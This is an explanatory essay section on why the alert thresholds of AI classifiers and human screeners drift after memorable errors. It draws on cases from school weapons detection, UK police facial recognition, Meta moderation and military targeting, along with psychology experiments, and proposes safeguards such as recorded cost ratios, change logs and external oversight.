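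Omnilert and the school system both said that the technology had worked as intended. Baltimore County responded by reminding staff of the procedures in their annual training. On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*, Griffith (2026) quotes their complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

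## Why thresholds move under pressure

An operator can raise the system's threshold after a false alarm like the one at Kenwood High School, or lower it after a missed gun. Either change might be right, but the pressure to make it often comes from a single memorable error, which is weak evidence that the old threshold was wrong.

### Telling a threshold shift from a change in the evidence

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a year later the false-alarm rate has roughly doubled. Someone may have lowered the threshold, or the evidence may have got worse, perhaps because users have adopted slang the classifier doesn't know. The hit rate shows which happened. In the table, c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two groups, as in the shooter task.

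| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Lower threshold | 90% | 11% | 2.5 | −0.03 |
| Worse evidence | 70% | 9% | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| Better evidence | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 0.39 |

If hits and false alarms rise or fall together, the threshold has probably moved. If one rises while the other falls, discriminability has changed. If only one changes, both the threshold and discriminability have changed.

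This check needs known dangerous cases. With 100 planted cases each year, a rise in hits from 80 to 90 is barely distinguishable from chance. The formula for d′ can also mislead when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. If the dangerous people in the invented population had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 4 would raise the calculated d′ from 2.5 to 3.3, even though the classifier had not improved. Comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate avoids that mistake.

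Under the cost rule, a threshold should move when the base rate, the harm from either kind of error or the action that follows a flag changes. In the invented population, the best threshold is 2.27 if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It falls to 1.50 if dangerous people become ten times as common, if a miss becomes ten times as bad, or if the operator finds a response that prevents as many attacks and does a tenth of the harm to innocent people.

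An operator may also learn that one of these values was wrong, but a single miss rarely shows that. At a threshold of 2.27, the classifier has a 93% chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous people even when it works as designed.

### The Police National Database

British police chiefs raised a threshold for a good reason in 2024 and lowered it again within weeks. In March 2024 the National Physical Laboratory shared draft findings with the Home Office that the software searching the Police National Database was potentially biased, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September, according to Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents.

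The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the bias fell significantly. But the share of searches that produced a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 more would have ended without a possible match. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

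The software stayed the same, so both changes were threshold shifts. The first had a justification, because police chiefs had just learned that false matches were more common for some groups than they had assumed. The second would have been justified if the higher threshold was missing many real suspects. But a count of leads can't establish that, because it includes people the software wrongly suggested.

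The laboratory's figures don't establish how many of the lost leads were real. Its strictest setting still found the right person in 92% of searches where that person was in the database. If the police's higher threshold did as well, the right person was in the database in at most about 15% of searches. At least 41% of searches at the old threshold would then have returned only strangers, and nearly half of the searches for people who weren't in the database would have produced a false match. The laboratory measured a much lower false match rate, 8%, for white men, who make up most of those arrested, even at a threshold of 0.70.

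A large share of the lost leads were probably real matches, because police submit blurred pictures that score lower than the laboratory's clear ones. The police could have measured this by taking a few hundred of the lost leads and counting those that later investigation had confirmed.

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It added that there was "human involvement in every step of the process" and that officers took no further action without a careful review. In another answer in March 2026, Jones said the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

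Human review is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold, because a false match wastes only a few minutes if a reviewer rejects it. But the argument depends on how good the review is. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes an inspection that found some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

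By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about alleged wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, including the arrest of an Asian man accused of a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how the Home Office tracked such cases.

The replacement has taken longer than the Home Office first suggested. In December 2025 it expected police to test the new algorithm early in 2026, but in late March Jones said the test would come "in the coming months". She said the investment in the new national system was £26 million. CaraComp reports that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56%, the police are not using the stricter threshold, but the two percentages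 may be based on different searches.

Better software would ease the conflict between treating people fairly and generating leads. Biometric Update reported that the new algorithm made no errors over a range of thresholds in the laboratory's test, so on similar pictures police could move the threshold within that range without adding errors. On worse pictures, a force short of leads would have the same reason as before to lower the threshold. The committee noted that ministers had said only that police *can* use the algorithm at unbiased settings, and asked whether police must do so.

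### Meta's confidence levels

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to hide comments that are probably hostile. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023) that the company normally required 80% confidence before hiding a comment. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

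If those percentages were well calibrated, only a change in how much harm each kind of mistake does could justify the new levels, because a calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. An 80% requirement makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up, and a 25% requirement makes sense if leaving the hostile one up is three times as bad as hiding the harmless one. Meta might have believed the latter, since a threat may do more harm during a war, but silencing someone who is describing an air strike may also do more harm then.

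A classifier calibrated in peacetime gives probabilities that are too low once hostile comments become more common. If the odds that a comment was hostile had risen sixfold, a comment scored at 40% would have had an 80% chance of being hostile. For a comment scored at 25% to have the same chance, the odds would have had to rise twelvefold. Meta could therefore have kept its real standard constant, but outsiders would need its figures for each region to know.

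Meta described the changes as temporary. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, found in *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. In that case, an automated system had removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near the Gaza hospital. Meta had also rejected the user's appeal automatically, so no person had reviewed the removal made under the lower threshold.

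In January 2025 Meta reversed course and said it would require much more confidence before taking content down. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that the company was removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

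Meta's first results resemble those of a threshold shift, but the threshold's effect cannot be separated from that of other changes Meta made. In May 2025 Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in one quarter, while bullying and harassment had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hateful content, so posts that are now allowed no longer count as misses, and it had stopped searching automatically for less serious violations.

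### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used a system called Lavender to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as possible targets. One officer said this total kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

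Another officer described pressure from superiors for more targets, and said that on days without enough high-scoring ones, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A shortage of targets does not change the chance that a given person is a militant or the harm of killing a civilian. If this account is accurate, it is the clearest case here of an unjustified threshold change.

The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would not have been militants. Accuracy would have fallen whenever the army lowered the threshold, because the people added would have had the weakest evidence against them.

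The Israeli military denied the account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Abraham's sources had also said that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

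That correction concerns how carefully people reviewed the targets. It doesn't settle whether commanders lowered the required confidence level when targets ran short, and it attributes responsibility for that level to them rather than to the software. Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without the scores, the thresholds and the dates the thresholds changed.

### Anxious officers

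Danger to the person deciding can have a similar effect. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans, 2012), 36 police officers responded to video suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. Each officer took the test twice. A cannon beside the screen could fire small plastic bullets at them in one test and was switched off in the other.

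With the cannon on, the officers were more anxious and mistakenly shot more of the suspects who surrendered. They also shot sooner and less accurately at armed suspects. The cannon did not seem to change where they looked, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on their expectation of a threat than on what they saw. Both the earlier shots and the additional mistaken ones are consistent with a lower threshold for shooting.

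The change follows the cost rule from the officer's point of view, because being slow to shoot now hurts. But a mistaken shot harms a surrendering man as much as before, and a police force has to count both harms. Practice did not remove the effect. In *Persistence of Threat-Induced Errors in Police Officers' Shooting Decisions* (2015), the same researchers tested 57 Dutch officers before and after three weeks of exercises, and the cannon caused as many extra mistakes afterwards as before.

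### When targets become rare

People who search for rare things tend to raise their threshold for reporting one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of various objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

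Some of those misses may have been slips by people used to pressing "no" quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. However, Wolfe's group found that many misses remained with harder pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues compared hits with false alarms in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) and concluded that rarity had moved the searchers' threshold without changing their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

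Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

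When targets are rare, weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms justifies a stricter threshold and some extra misses, in radiology as in luggage screening. The radiologists' stricter threshold is therefore a problem only if it rose further than the harm of a missed cancer justifies.

David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. Participants judged hundreds of computer-generated faces, one at a time. The faces ranged from very threatening to not threatening at all. For some participants, the share of threatening faces gradually fell from half to 6%. These participants began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless.

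The same pattern appeared when people judged whether dots were blue or purple and whether research proposals were ethical. With the dots, it persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rare or paid them to stay consistent.

Under the cost rule, people should have demanded about 16 times as much evidence when the base rate fell from 50% to 6%. But people in the experiment were deciding what to call a face they could see clearly, not guessing at a hidden fact such as whether a bag contained a knife, so their meaning of "threatening" seems to have broadened. A moderator who sees few explicit threats may likewise start to treat rudeness as a threat, and an operator who looks only at the number of flags won't notice the change.

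Feedback may explain why rarity raised the threshold in one set of experiments and lowered it in the other. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues had people classify coloured dots. When the experimenters told participants after each answer whether it was right, rarity raised their threshold, as in the luggage searches, but without feedback it lowered it.

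People who review threats usually learn little about which flags were right, so this evidence suggests their standards will tend to loosen. But the radiologists got no immediate feedback either, and they missed more cancers when cancer was rare. An operator can't safely assume which way standards will move and has to measure the change.

### The errors people notice

In many of these cases, a publicised miss or an attack led to a lower threshold, and a large number of false alarms led to a higher one. OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users around the time of the Tumbler Ridge killings, and Meta demanded more confidence after counting its mistaken removals. The police database is a partial exception. Its threshold rose because of false matches, but it fell again because police were missing leads, before any particular missed criminal had made the news.

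Visibility explains all three better than publicity alone. A detective notices immediately when a search returns nothing, but strangers whom the software wrongly suggests as matches may never find out. In 2024, few people outside the police and the Home Office could speak up for those strangers. Ministers first heard of the bias in October, the month of the reversal. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it more than a year later and called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

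Suppose the operator in the invented population lowers the threshold slightly after every miss and raises it by the same amount after every false alarm it hears about. The threshold will drift until misses are as frequent as the false alarms the operator hears about.

| False alarms the operator hears about | Threshold settles near | Dangerous people flagged, of ten | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
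| All | 4.29 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.67 | 6.3 | 3,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.50 | 9.3 | 67,000 |

No row depends on how bad either error is. The operator could believe it is learning from experience while complaints and headlines determine how many people it flags. Real organisations react less mechanically, and one massacre can outweigh thousands of complaints, but their thresholds still drift, and more suddenly.

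### Safeguards

An operator can protect itself by writing down its cost ratio before anything goes wrong. Suppose it has recorded a ratio of 10,000, which puts the threshold at 2.27, and a manager proposes lowering the threshold to 1.50 after a miss makes the news. The new threshold would catch 1.7 more dangerous people on average and flag another 55,000 harmless ones. To defend it, the manager must argue that a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, or that dangerous people are ten times as common as everyone thought. Either may be true, but other people can check the argument against the recorded ratio.

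A log of changes lets them do so later. Each entry should give the old and new thresholds, the reason, the expected effect on both kinds of error, the person responsible and the date the change expires. British practice falls well short of this. Biometric Update reports that South Wales Police officers need a "full rationale" to lower the threshold on the force's live cameras. But PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* cites a Home Office source who said the government keeps no record of each force's settings, because forces publish them on their own websites. If a website shows only the current threshold, readers can't tell that it was changed for a month and then changed back.

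Expiry dates matter most in emergencies. Suffolk Police have said they might lower the threshold on their live cameras after a terrorist attack to find the suspects. The cost rule could support this, because the suspects are more likely than usual to be nearby and missing them could be disastrous. Neither reason applies to a shoplifter on the same watchlist, so the lower threshold should apply only to the suspects' photographs and end when the search ends.

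An operator can test whether a threshold change does what it intended, both before and after making it. Before the change, it can rerun past cases at the new threshold and have reviewers examine a sample of the results that would change. Afterwards, it can add cases whose correct result is known and compare hits with false alarms, as in the first table of this section, separately for each group the change might affect. Jones told Parliament in April 2026 that police algorithms bought with Home Office money must undergo independent tests for bias, which help determine the setting. If a force later moves outside the tested settings, those tests no longer cover its use of the algorithm.

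Human reviewers' thresholds also need testing. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop searchers from becoming too strict, and most failed. Short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and searchers learned immediately whether they were right. The searchers then kept a good threshold through a stretch of rare targets without feedback. Regular sessions with known cases might do the same for people who review threats. Those sessions would also need to include harmless cases that look alarming, or the practice could teach reviewers to flag everything.

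An operator can still choose a cost ratio to justify a decision it has already made, and its "full rationale" can be weak, so someone outside the organisation needs the power to reject a threshold change. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that would monitor compliance and enforce standards for facial recognition. With access to the forces' logs and test results, such a body could have asked in October 2024 how many of the missing leads had been real.
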